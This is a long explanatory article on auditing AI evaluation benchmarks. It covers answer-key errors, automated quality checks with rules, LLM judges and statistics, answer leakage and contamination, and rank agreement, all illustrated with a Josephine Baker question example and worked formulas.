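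In all five fields where corrections were made, the most common fault in the answer keys was a wrong answer. For example, the key to one medical question placed the damage that causes an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brain. In computer science, about 95% of the faults in the question text were formatting errors, such as broken LaTeX.

Correcting the test raised average scores by 7 to 10 points according to the paper's summary, and by 7.8 to 11.5 points for the seven models in its results table. On the items whose question or key had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Since the other items stayed the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed items gives the share of items that changed. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95/38.04, or 26%.

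The formula above then reproduces its original score. GPT-5.2 got about 40% on the unchanged items and 14.4% on the faulty ones:

$$0.74 \times 40\% + 0.26 \times 14.4\% \approx 33.4\%$$

After the corrections, it scored 52.5% on the repaired items and 40% on the rest. The repaired items may have been easier. The experts also saw answers that models had proposed, which could have shifted some of the corrected answers towards the answers models tend to give.

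Other audits of HLE looked only at physics and found different error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wrong or physically impossible answer key for 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions. Physicists in the audit by Ansari and colleagues excluded 86 of 202 questions, but they also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as faults. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error.

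Their audit also shows how the choice of which items to check can affect the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the physicists had read only questions that this model had failed on every attempt. Removing 86 failures from 202 questions would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82% even if the model's answers stayed the same. The excluded questions seem to have been faulty, so much of the gain is probably deserved. But faulty questions stayed in the test if the model happened to get them "right" or if only other models had failed them. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol before the audit and 3 points behind after it. Reading a random sample, or the failures of every model, would have been fairer.

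Corrections don't always change how models rank. In HLE-Verified, the seven models kept their order, except that two were no longer tied. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an analysis of twelve multiple-choice tests in which removing badly written questions changed the rankings more than removing questions at random. The remaining questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty, so bad writing may not fully explain the change.

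## Can language models find the bad items themselves?

Reading a random sample shows roughly how many items are bad, but it doesn't find the bad items outside it. At five minutes an item, one person would need about 900 hours to read all 10,787 items in KGQAGen-10k. Khudov's automated audit checked 3,670 wine questions in under five and a half hours and cost about $76.

The sensitivity of such an audit is the share of bad items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good items that it does not flag. Both are needed to judge an audit, because one that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

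### Rules, judges and statistics

Some of Khudov's nine checks are fixed rules, some ask language models for a verdict, and some look at the set as a whole.

A rule is an ordinary program that looks for one known fault. For instance, one rule catches questions that copy their source. It finds the longest run of characters that the question shares with the source fact and divides its length by the length of the fact. A question gets a warning at 0.45 and fails at 0.65. "In which city was the dancer Josephine Baker born?" shares a run of 16 characters with the 73-character sentence about Baker's birth, so it scores 0.22 and passes. "Josephine Baker was born Freda Josephine McDonald in which city?" shares a run of 53, so it scores 0.73 and fails.

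Rules can't tell whether a key is true. Khudov leaves that to his panel of three LLM judges.

Statistics catch faults that no single item shows. There is nothing wrong with an item whose answer is B, but if B is right too often, a model can gain marks by guessing it. Suppose the keys of 1,000 items are A 200 times, B 310, C 280 and D 210, when chance would give about 250 each. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences and divides them by the expected count:

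$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E} = \frac{2500 + 3600 + 900 + 1600}{250} = 34.4$$

With four options, a chi-squared value above 11.3 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a builder who gets one should shuffle the options. Similar tests show whether right answers tend to be longer than distractors, and whether a simple program can recognise the questions that came from templates.

| Check | Kind | Kappa against human ratings | Questions removed |
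|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or promotional wording | Rule | 0.71 | 60 |
| Question copies the source fact | Rule | 0.83 | 63 |
| Distractor from the wrong category of wine | Rule | 0.91 | 9 |
| Widely grown grape, with a region as the answer | Rule | 0.69 | 183 |
| Wrong key | Three judges | 0.78 | 47 |
| Answerable without the source | Three judges | 0.007 | 0 |
| Wrong difficulty label | One judge | 0.74 | 0 (1,259 relabelled) |
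| Position and length of the right answer | Statistics | 0.65 | 0 |
| Recognisable template style | Statistics | 0.62 | 0 |

Some questions failed more than one check, so the total removed was 341, or 9.3% of the candidates. The grape rule accounts for over half of them, and thinking of it required knowing wine. A similar rule for questions about people could flag any question that gives a birthplace and asks for a name, such as "Which dancer was born in St. Louis?" But such a broad rule also removes good questions, because an extra detail may narrow the answer to one. In Khudov's list of thresholds, the grape rule can only give a warning, yet he dropped all 183 questions it flagged.

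Three reviewers with professional wine qualifications separately rated 50 questions on eight points, including whether the key was right and whether the question was ambiguous. To decide which checks to trust, Khudov then computed Cohen's kappa between each check and the reviewers. He made any check below 0.6 advisory, recording its flags but not deleting questions because of them, since a check that people disagree with would delete questions they consider good. Only the check for questions answerable without the source scored below 0.6. It had flagged 1,601 questions, nearly half the set.

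Fifty questions are too few to show reliably whether a check's kappa is above or below 0.6. If the reviewers find a fault in 10 of them, and a check flags 8 of those 10 and 2 good ones, kappa is 0.75. If the check had missed three more faulty questions, kappa would have been 0.51, and the check would have become advisory.

The sample also wasn't purely random, because it included extra questions that had failed or nearly failed the checks. This was sensible, since the panel rejected only 1.3% of the keys and a random 50 would probably have contained at most one rejected key. But agreement on a sample weighted toward suspicious questions may not carry over to the whole set.

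Khudov was also one of the three reviewers and settled their disagreements. If he thinks a grape question is ambiguous for the same reason he wrote the grape rule, part of the kappa measures his agreement with himself. Reviewers who had no part in writing the checks would give a fairer test.

### Two judges and a clinician

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, show more clearly which faults judges miss. They used a language model to write medical questions for training other models, and one clinician read 60 items from an early version and rejected ten. They then gave the same 60 items to two LLM judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B:

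| Fault | Found by the clinician | Of these, found by Gemini | Of these, found by Gemma | Kappa, Gemini / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.52 / 0.42 |
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.23 / 0.29 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Invented content | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 / 0.09 |

Neither judge found more than half of the faults in any category. Gemini did best on ambiguity and both did worst on invented content, but the counts are too small for a firm ranking. Finding one fault out of four is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 5% to 70%. No second reader checked the clinician's verdicts.

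The judges did better on a broader question, which asked them to rate each item on five general criteria, such as safety and clarity. A negative rating on any of them counted as a flag. Gemini flagged nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected, and Gemma flagged eight. But they also flagged 17 and 11, respectively, of the 50 items that the clinician had accepted, so only about a third of Gemini's 26 flags were on rejected items.

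That helps in choosing which items to read, but it isn't a good reason to delete one. With Gemini's list, a clinician could have read 26 items instead of 60 and still found nine of the ten bad ones.

### Items that every model misses

Another way to find bad items is to check the replies of the models being tested. Of the 97 wine questions that all sixteen model set-ups missed, Khudov removed 54 as defective and 9 as borderline, and kept 34 that were just hard.

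All 54 had passed the audit. None of its nine checks tests for duplicate options, for example, though one line of code can find identical ones.

Sixteen models guessing at random among four options would all miss a question only 1% of the time. When all sixteen miss it, something is usually drawing them away from the answer key, and it helps to check whether they chose the same option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checked this for three models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every usable reply gave the same option, and that option differed from the key.

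Models agreeing on an answer that differs from the key doesn't prove the key is wrong, because models make similar mistakes. When two of the models in that study were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to break the link between the models' answers. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) likewise treats agreement against the key as a reason to review a question. Its researchers checked three questions by hand. One had independent evidence of a wrong key, one was ambiguous and one listed the same distractor twice.

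Shared mistakes also weaken panels of judges. If three judges each err on 10% of items independently, a majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. If they always err together, the majority will be wrong on 10%, the same as a single judge.

More seriously, deleting only the items that every model misses can't change the order of the models. Each model scored zero on those items, so removing them raises every score by the same proportion. On the wine test, o3's 2,729 correct answers were 82.0% of the 3,329 questions that passed the audit and 83.6% of the 3,266 left after the review. A fault that favours one model over another has to be in a question that at least one model got "right", and the review didn't cover those questions.

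It also misses every fault that makes a question easier. All sixteen models might pick William Baker as the husband from whom Josephine Baker took her surname, because the name gives away the answer. They might also all choose *Un vent de folie* as the revue where she first wore the banana skirt, if they share the generator's mistake, and all be marked correct against a wrong key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) notes that an ambiguous question can similarly go undetected when every model reads it the way its writer did. It also reports that in four well-known tests, the share of bad questions was larger than the share that leading models got wrong, so those models must have been marked correct on some bad questions.

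A fairer review would include some items that all the models got right and others that only some got right. Items that weak models get right and strong ones miss are especially suspicious. Item response theory, a statistical method from school testing, can find these by estimating how hard each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers who read the items flagged in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found, among other faults, wrong answer keys that newer tests had copied unchecked from older ones.

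Automatic deletion is even riskier. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave a model eight attempts at each multiple-choice question and dropped the question if the model never chose the keyed answer. This removed about 8% of the questions overall and 8.4% of those with human-written keys. For training data, losing some hard questions may be acceptable. In a test, the same filter would inflate the model's score by removing the questions it can't answer.

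### Comparing the parts of an item

Each part of an item can look fine on its own and still not fit the others. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built a system called BenchGuard to find such mismatches in tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. Each task has an instruction, a reference solution, a grading program and a software environment. BenchGuard puts all four into one prompt and has a language model go through them in order:

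1. Work out what the instruction asks for.
2. Check that the reference solution does that.
3. Check that the grading program tests for that, and accepts other valid solutions.
4. Look for gaps and contradictions in the instruction.
5. Look for files or software that the environment lacks.
6. Merge findings that one fix would resolve, split those that need two, and cite the lines that show each fault.

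In one task, the instruction was to list drugs as SMILES codes, which describe molecules in text, but the grading program searched for the name "Foscarnet". Several rounds of human review had missed this.

For a question set, the parts to compare are the question, the key and the grading rule. Here are some mismatches that could occur in items about Baker:

| Question | Key | Grading rule | Mismatch |
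|---|---|---|---|
| In which city was Josephine Baker born? | Missouri | Exact match | The key isn't a city |
| When was Josephine Baker born? | June 3, 1906 | Exact match | The rule rejects "3 June 1906" |
| Who directed *Siren of the Tropics*? | Mario Nalpas and Henri Étiévant | Reply contains a name from the key | The rule accepts one director as a full answer |

A judge that sees only the question and key can catch the first fault but not the other two.

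BenchGuard also asks the model to rate its confidence in each finding from 0 to 1. It labels findings "confirmed" from 0.8, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and hides the rest. Tu and colleagues warn that the scores are "not calibrated probabilities", so a score of 0.9 does not mean that about nine in ten such findings are real. An expert still has to check "confirmed" findings, but the scores may help the expert decide which findings to read first.

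BenchGuard was tested on 50 biology tasks in which experts had separately found 24 faults. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20. Only 11 were found by at least three of the five, so requiring a majority would have lost nearly half of what the models found. A majority vote makes sense if a program will delete flagged items automatically. If people will read the flagged items, it is better to include everything any model finds.

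The five models produced 383 findings, of which 272 didn't match any fault on the experts' list. Tu and colleagues sorted these 272 in under an hour. Most were minor or debatable, but 24 pointed to what looked like real contradictions. Many of these 24 were repeats, leaving five separate problems that the experts had missed.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 tests, including ordinary question sets. Their system, which used Claude Opus 4.7, flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Of the 56 major findings they reviewed by hand, 73% were right and another 18% were partly right. In maths and science, where a program usually compares the reply with a fixed key, about two-thirds of the faults were in the wording of the question. Wording faults are likely to be similarly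 common in a generated question set, which is a problem because one of the two medical judges found only five of the ten ambiguous questions and the other found only three.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge's flags include good items and leave out bad ones, so the share of items that it flags isn't the error rate. If people have measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula can correct for both. Let $t$ be the true share of bad items and $f$ the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of the bad items that it catches and the good items that it flags by mistake:

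$$f = \text{sens} \times t + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - t)$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{f + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Doctors have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A judge flags 12% of 1,000 items, and has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then 0.07 / 0.45, or about 15.6%:

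| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 42 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 78 | 802 | 880 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

Deleting everything the judge flagged would remove 42 good items and leave 78 bad ones, so 8.9% of the remaining test would be bad. The flagged share can also overestimate the share of bad items. With this judge, that happens whenever fewer than 9.1% of the items are bad, because the false alarms then outnumber the bad items it misses.

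The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for error in these estimates. The paper covers judges that grade replies, but the interval works the same way for judges that look for bad items. If the two rates in the example came from 120 items that people had also checked, 20 bad and 100 good, the 95% interval for the true rate of bad items would run from about 3% to 27%.

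If those 120 items were a random sample of the test itself, the builder could ignore the judge and use the human verdicts. Twenty bad items out of 120 would give a much narrower Wilson interval, 11% to 24%. The correction helps only if the judge is accurate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried seven judges on comparisons of chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough to improve on human ratings alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier task.

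The correction is more useful for a builder who keeps producing new batches and can't have people read a sample of each one. It then depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on the new batch as on the old one, and that can fail. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues improved their pipeline after the clinician's audit and ran the same broad screen on a sample of the final data, where Gemini flagged 12.2%. On the 60 early items, its sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.66, so the formula gives

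$$\frac{0.122 + 0.66 - 1}{0.90 + 0.66 - 1} = -0.39$$

An error rate of −39% is impossible. With a specificity of 0.66, Gemini should have flagged about a third of the items even if all of them were good, so it must have behaved differently on the final data. The early version contained truncated answers, which the researchers later regenerated, and the cleaner items may have caused fewer false alarms. The early audit therefore can't be used to correct the later count, and someone would have to read a sample of the final data to learn its error rate.

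## How do answers leak, and how is leakage measured?

A question with a correct, well-sourced answer key can still fail to test what it is meant to if a model can get the answer another way. The question or the options may give the answer away, or, in a test of how well the model looks things up, it may remember the fact from training. A question set can be free of one kind of leak and have many of another, so each kind needs its own check.

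### Answers in the question

The question about which husband gave Josephine Baker her surname leaks its answer in the most obvious way, by including part of it. A program can catch this by searching the question for each word of the correct answer, apart from words like "the" and "of".

The search for leaked answers should cover everything the model will see. Suppose the program that assembles the prompt prints the title of the source entry above each question. If an item asks who called her 12 adopted children the Rainbow Tribe, the title "Josephine Baker" gives away the answer.

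Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, found two leaks like this in a test of agents that had to correct rejected requests to a recipe service. The test compared plain-English error messages with messages that also listed the exact changes to make. In an early version, agents did about equally well with both. But the plain messages also contained the fix, such as the brand of flour to use, and the program was copying the researchers' notes on what counted as success into every prompt. After they removed both leaks, the detailed messages led by 37 and 40 percentage points on the two Claude models. They now run a script that searches every field the model sees for known answers and stops the test if it finds one. A question set needs the same search of its titles, file names and instructions.

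A question can also leak its answer more subtly, by copying the source's wording. "Josephine Baker was born Freda Josephine McDonald in which city?" doesn't contain "St. Louis", but a model that saw the entry in training may be able to finish the sentence from memory. In an open-book test, a simple word search will find the passage. Khudov's wine test therefore has a rule against copying the source fact, which fails a question at 0.65.

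It doesn't take much to slip past this rule. Two commas and a change of verb are enough:

| Question | Longest shared run | Source words kept in order |
|---|---|---|
| In which city was the dancer Josephine Baker born? | 16 of 73 characters (0.22) | 3 of 11 (0.27) |
| Josephine Baker, born Freda Josephine McDonald, came from which city? | 30 of 73 characters (0.41) | 6 of 11 (0.55) |
| Josephine Baker was born Freda Josephine McDonald in which city? | 53 of 73 characters (0.73) | 8 of 11 (0.73) |

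The middle question scores below 0.45, the level at which Khudov's program gives a warning. The last column counts how many words of the source sentence appear in the question in the same order, allowing other words in between. By this count, the middle question is closer to the bad one than to the good one, which seems right.

The ratio also depends on the length of the source text the program divides by. It works for Khudov's facts because they are single sentences, but against a 1,000-character chunk, the worst question in the table would score only 0.05.

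### Answers in the options

HaluEval QA is a set that pairs each correct answer with an invented one, to test whether models can spot the invention. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ignored the questions and described each answer with six numbers:

- how many negative words it contains, such as "no" or "never"
- whether it starts with one
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
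- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how many of the words are different

They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weights the six numbers and turns the total into a probability that the answer is correct. It had an AUC of 0.973 on answers that were not used to fit it.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

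$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{right} > s_{wrong}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{right} = s_{wrong})$$

If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 means the formula does no better than a coin toss.

In HaluEval QA, nearly all of the leak comes from length. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and removing the features that describe length and vocabulary lowers the AUC to 0.544. A generator with a loose prompt could easily create the same leak in the Baker example by pairing the correct answer, "St. Louis", with the invented "She was born in New York City, where she later danced on Broadway".

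The leak has also spread. HaluBench, a later test, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and on those the six numbers give an AUC of 0.971. Other tests leak less, and in different ways:

| Test | AUC | What gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | Length |
| MedHallu (medical answers) | 0.821 | Length (0.710 by itself) and other features |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.715 | Mostly negative words |
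| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.509 | Almost nothing |

TruthfulQA is a debatable case of leakage. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones, but "nothing happens" is often the true reply to a question about a superstition. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the wording of answers in a general test of truthfulness still shouldn't reveal so much about which ones are correct.

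### Limits on option length

Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026), in *MS-Exam-Gen*, generated multiple-choice questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis. Their checks flagged 1,217 of the 1,293 questions in an early pool of hard ones as guessable or weak, so they replaced the whole pool and set limits on length:

| | Hard questions | Questions that combine several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Words in each option | 8 to 60 | 14 to 70 |
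| How much longer the right option may be, in words | 4 | 2 |
| How much longer it may be, as a ratio | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| May the right option be the single longest? | Yes | No |

The right option was the single longest in 68.1% of questions in the old pool and 6.6% in the new one. Basit and colleagues also trained a simple program to pick the answer from the form of the options, and its success rate fell from 65.7% to 36.4%.

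Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the new questions still leak. The limits may be part of the reason, since the right option is almost never the longest. If every question had a single longest option, a model that always avoided it and guessed among the other three would be right 93.4%/3, or 31%, of the time. The right option should be the longest about a quarter of the time.

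These limits are meant for options that are phrases or sentences. They make no sense for names, since "New York City" has 1.5 times as many words as "St. Louis". With short answers, it is better to check that, across the whole set, the right option is longest, shortest and so on about as often as chance would predict.

### Showing a model only the options

A more general check is to hide the question, show a model the options in random order, and ask which one is most likely to be the answer. On 1,000 items with four options, guessing will nearly always score between 22% and 28%, so a higher score is a sign of leakage. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained to answer from the options alone and scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing would score 50%.

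This check will catch cues that nobody thought to count, but it can also give false alarms. If the options are whole statements, such as "Josephine Baker was born in St. Louis" and "Josephine Baker was born in Paris", a model can use facts about Baker to pick the true one without the question. The six-number formula avoids this problem because it doesn't use factual knowledge. So if a model does well on the options alone and the formula doesn't, the cause may be the model's factual knowledge rather than bad writing.

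Answer position needs a separate check, because models can favour certain letters. Basit and colleagues presented each of 100 questions in four orders, so that the right option appeared once under each letter. Across 11 models, the score changed by 2.8 points on average and by as much as 9, and nine of the models showed some effect of position. Shuffling the options once, when building the set, removes any pattern in the answer key but not the effect of the model's preference. Averaging over the four orders removes both, but takes four times as many model runs.

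### Repairing a set that leaks

Namjoo and colleagues repair a set by deleting the pairs that contribute most to the leak. They give each pair $i$ the score

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0]$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the right and wrong answers on feature $f$, in standard deviations, $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference over the whole set, and $\beta_f$ is the feature's weight in the formula. The last term is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the set, and 0 otherwise. On TruthfulQA, for example, a pair scores high if the right answer has an extra "no" and gets 0 for that feature if the wrong answer has it.

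The program deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the formula and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then tries putting the deleted pairs back and keeps any that leave the AUC below the limit.

This reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476. The losses were uneven: only one of ten questions about politics was kept, while all 11 questions that depend on the speaker's location were. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the result is clean only with respect to these six features.

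To test whether the cues had mattered, the researchers wrote 131 new pairs in which the wrong answer had the style of a right one. They trained classifiers on either the full set or the cleaned one. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B got 26.7% of the new pairs right after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Deleting questions makes sense for a finished set that people already use. Someone still generating questions can more easily have the model rewrite the distractors. In HaluEval QA, cutting the invented answers to two or three words would probably remove most of the leak without losing any questions.

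### Answers in the model's memory

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 90.39% on FreebaseQA without the knowledge graph. That would be a high score on a test of what a model knows, but it means that fewer than 10% of the questions measure how well a system looks things up.

Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, and a system attached to it finds the right passage for a share $r$ of the questions. If the model always answers correctly with the right passage, and a wrong passage never misleads it, the score is

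$$k + (1-k)\,r$$

A poor system that finds half of the passages and a good one that finds 90% would then score as follows:

| Share the model already knows | Poor system | Good system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 91% | 36 points |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with real systems in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. GPT-5 answered half of a sample of 74 HotpotQA questions without any documents, and it scored between 84% and 87% with each of four quite different retrieval systems.

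They propose two numbers for any retrieval test. The leakage error, which should be low, is the score without documents. The answerability accuracy, which should be high, is the score with exactly the right documents minus the score without any. Xia divides by this same difference when measuring how much of a source's possible benefit a model gets.

Writing new questions about old facts doesn't prevent leakage. Without the graph, GPT-4.1 answered 47% of the KGQAGen-10k test questions exactly as in the key, and 57% when a judge accepted other wordings. GPT-4.1 had also written the questions, but GPT-4o, which had not, got 54% by the judge's count. These models could not have seen the new questions in training, but the facts came from Wikidata, and many are also on Wikipedia and elsewhere.

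A model can still answer a newly worded question about Josephine Baker's birthplace from memory, because her entry has been online for years, in many languages and copies. New wording only prevents the model from having memorized the question itself.

Remembering the question is contamination in the narrow sense, and it spoils knowledge tests too. A model that has seen the item and its key in training gets the point whether or not it knows the subject. Wrong keys can help detect this. In the WebQSP dataset, the key to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. Knowledge of tennis would not lead a model to answer a "where" question with a year, so a model that gives this answer has probably seen the dataset.

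### The dispute over the wine questions

Khudov tried to measure how many of his questions models could answer from memory. Without the source fact, the panel of three LLM judges could solve about 83% of a sample of 50 questions, and human reviewers could solve about 12%. Agreement between the panel and the reviewers was almost exactly what chance would produce (Cohen's kappa of 0.007).

Khudov concludes that the judges overstate leakage because they learned so much about wine in training that they treat specialist facts as general knowledge. He therefore labelled the 1,601 questions that the panel flagged and kept them in the full set.

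The alternative is that the judges were right about models and the reviewers were right about people. Several things point that way:

- All sixteen model set-ups did better on the flagged questions than on the rest, by 27 to 40 points. The gap was still 25 to 32 points on average within each of the three upper difficulty levels, so it isn't just a matter of easy questions.
- The models took the test without the source facts. Each got a question with its options and returned one letter. The best of them, o3, scored 83.6%, about the share that the judges could solve.
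- Even on the questions that the panel had not flagged, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored around 70%.

The human figure of 12% (6 out of 50) is also odd, because someone guessing among four options would get about 25% right and would get 6 or fewer right only about 2% of the time. The 12% is therefore probably the share of questions that the reviewers considered answerable without the source, not the share they got right.

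The kappa doesn't help settle the matter either. When one side accepts 83% of the questions and the other 12%, kappa can't exceed about 0.05, even if the judges solved every question that the reviewers did.

Khudov was still right to keep the questions, but for a different reason. His test measures what models know about wine, so a question that many of them can answer is easy rather than leaked. A test of retrieval would have to exclude all 1,601. Khudov's names for the two groups, "closed-book" and "source-grounded", obscure this difference, because no model had a source for either group.

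Anyone who wants to know whether models can answer a question from memory should ask models. With multiple choice, the result needs a correction for guessing. If a model scores $s$ on questions with four options, and guesses when it doesn't know, the share it really knows is

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A score of 70% then means that the model knows about 60% of the answers. One attempt isn't enough to tell whether a model knows the answer to a single question. Before the audit, Khudov screened questions by giving them once to a Claude model, but a model that knows nothing will guess right a quarter of the time. If three models guess independently, all three will be right only 1.6% of the time. Removing the options and asking for a short answer is simpler still.

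### Recent, invented and secret material

There are several ways to keep a model from relying on memory, and they hide different things:

| Method | Are the questions new to the model? | Are the facts new to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| New questions about an old article | Yes | No |
| Questions about recent documents | Yes | Mostly, until newer models train on them |
| Invented names and facts | Yes | Yes |
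| Secret questions about an old article | Yes, for as long as they stay secret | No |

**Recent documents.** Shashidhar and colleagues collected documents from after 1 March 2025, in a set called TEMPORA-0325, to see whether models work from a document or from memory. This is hard to tell if the document was in the model's training data. The set covers government, company, legal, medical, sports and news pages, blogs, and a mixed group.

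The protection wears off as new models are trained. By December 2026 those documents were 21 months old, and the researchers had published them with more than 150,000 questions and answers based on them, so newer models may have trained on both. The collection must be newer than the newest model in the test, so researchers have to start again every few months. The method also can't be used for most subjects, because the events themselves have to be recent. Nothing in Baker's life is recent, so even a biography of her published last week would mostly repeat facts from the 1920s.

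**Invented facts.** Liu and colleagues built a system called SeedRG, which takes an existing question with its documents and replaces the names:

1. A model (GPT-4o mini) draws the question's reasoning as a graph, showing which fact leads to which.
2. It replaces each thing with an invented one of the same type, such as a band with another band, in the question, the answer and the documents.
3. It draws the graph again, and the system rejects the item if the shape has changed.
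4. A model gets the new question three times without the documents. If any reply contains the answer, the system tries other names.

A question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's singer became one about the singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony", a band that doesn't exist. For comparison, the researchers also had a model write new questions from scratch, with instructions to use different names and facts and to make the documents necessary. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 70 to 100 questions from each of three tests. These are the shares that the models got right without documents:

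| Test | Original questions | Written from scratch | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31% to 50% | 18% to 31% | 1% to 14% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 39% to 63% | 35% to 42% | 6% to 13% |
| QASC | 75% to 82% | 32% to 53% | 14% to 17% |

Telling the generator to avoid well-known facts isn't enough. One question written from scratch still asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which any of these models can answer from memory. Replacing the names worked far better. The 14% to 17% remaining on QASC is close to the 12.5% that guessing would give on its eight-option multiple-choice questions.

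For questions written from scratch, the model also confidently gave an answer that contradicted the new document in 53% to 70% of cases. For instance, the generator invented a band called The Echoes with a guitarist named Alex Chen, but there was a real band of that name, and the model gave its guitarist, Vic Briggs, as the answer. Liu and colleagues count these cases as factual inconsistencies and found none with SeedRG. However, the measure partly reflects how willing a model is to guess, and it doesn't detect whether a document contradicts itself.

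That could matter, because the altered questions are also much harder. Given exactly the right documents, GPT-5 scored 83.8% on the original HotpotQA questions and 43.2% on the altered ones. Losing the help of memory explains only part of the drop. On the originals, GPT-5 recovered at least 34 of the 50 points it had missed without the documents (68%). On the altered questions, it recovered 42 of 99 (42%). Either GPT-5 also uses what it knows when it reads, or replacing the names damaged some of the documents. Reading a sample of the altered documents would help to tell which.

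Baker's entry shows how replacement can go wrong. If a program renames her Odette Marlow but leaves the banana skirt and *La Folie du jour*, a model can still recognise her. If the program changes St. Louis to an invented city but leaves "Missouri", the passage still contains a clue to the answer. If it keeps her name and changes only the city, the item tests whether a model follows the document when it conflicts with the model's memory. That may be worth testing, but it is a different ability from finding the document.

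Invented facts also can't measure what a model knows about the world, so they suit only open-book tests.

Keeping the questions private stops them from ending up in training data, but a model can still know the facts behind them. It also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys, and outsiders found the errors in many published sets only because they could read them. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a company's model means sending the questions to that company.

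A compromise is to split the set at random, publish one half and keep the other secret. Until the first half has been public for a while, any model should do about equally well on both. If a later model gets 88% on 500 public questions and 74% on 500 secret ones, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the most likely explanation is that the public half was in its training data.

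## Do generated sets rank models as human-written sets do?

A generated set can be free of leaks and wrong answer keys and still rank models incorrectly. People often run a test to choose between models, so the ranking matters more to them than the exact scores. To check the ranking, researchers run the same models on a generated set and a human-written set about the same subject and see how well the results agree.

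### Two measures of agreement

Suppose four models take both tests:

| Model | Human-written set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 68% |
| C | 70% | 69% |
| D | 40% | 30% |

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

B and C swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Pearson's correlation uses the scores $x$ and $y$ themselves, and measures how close the points would lie to a straight line on a graph:

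$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here it is 0.93. Both measures range from −1 to 1, and neither changes if every model scores 20 points lower on the generated set.

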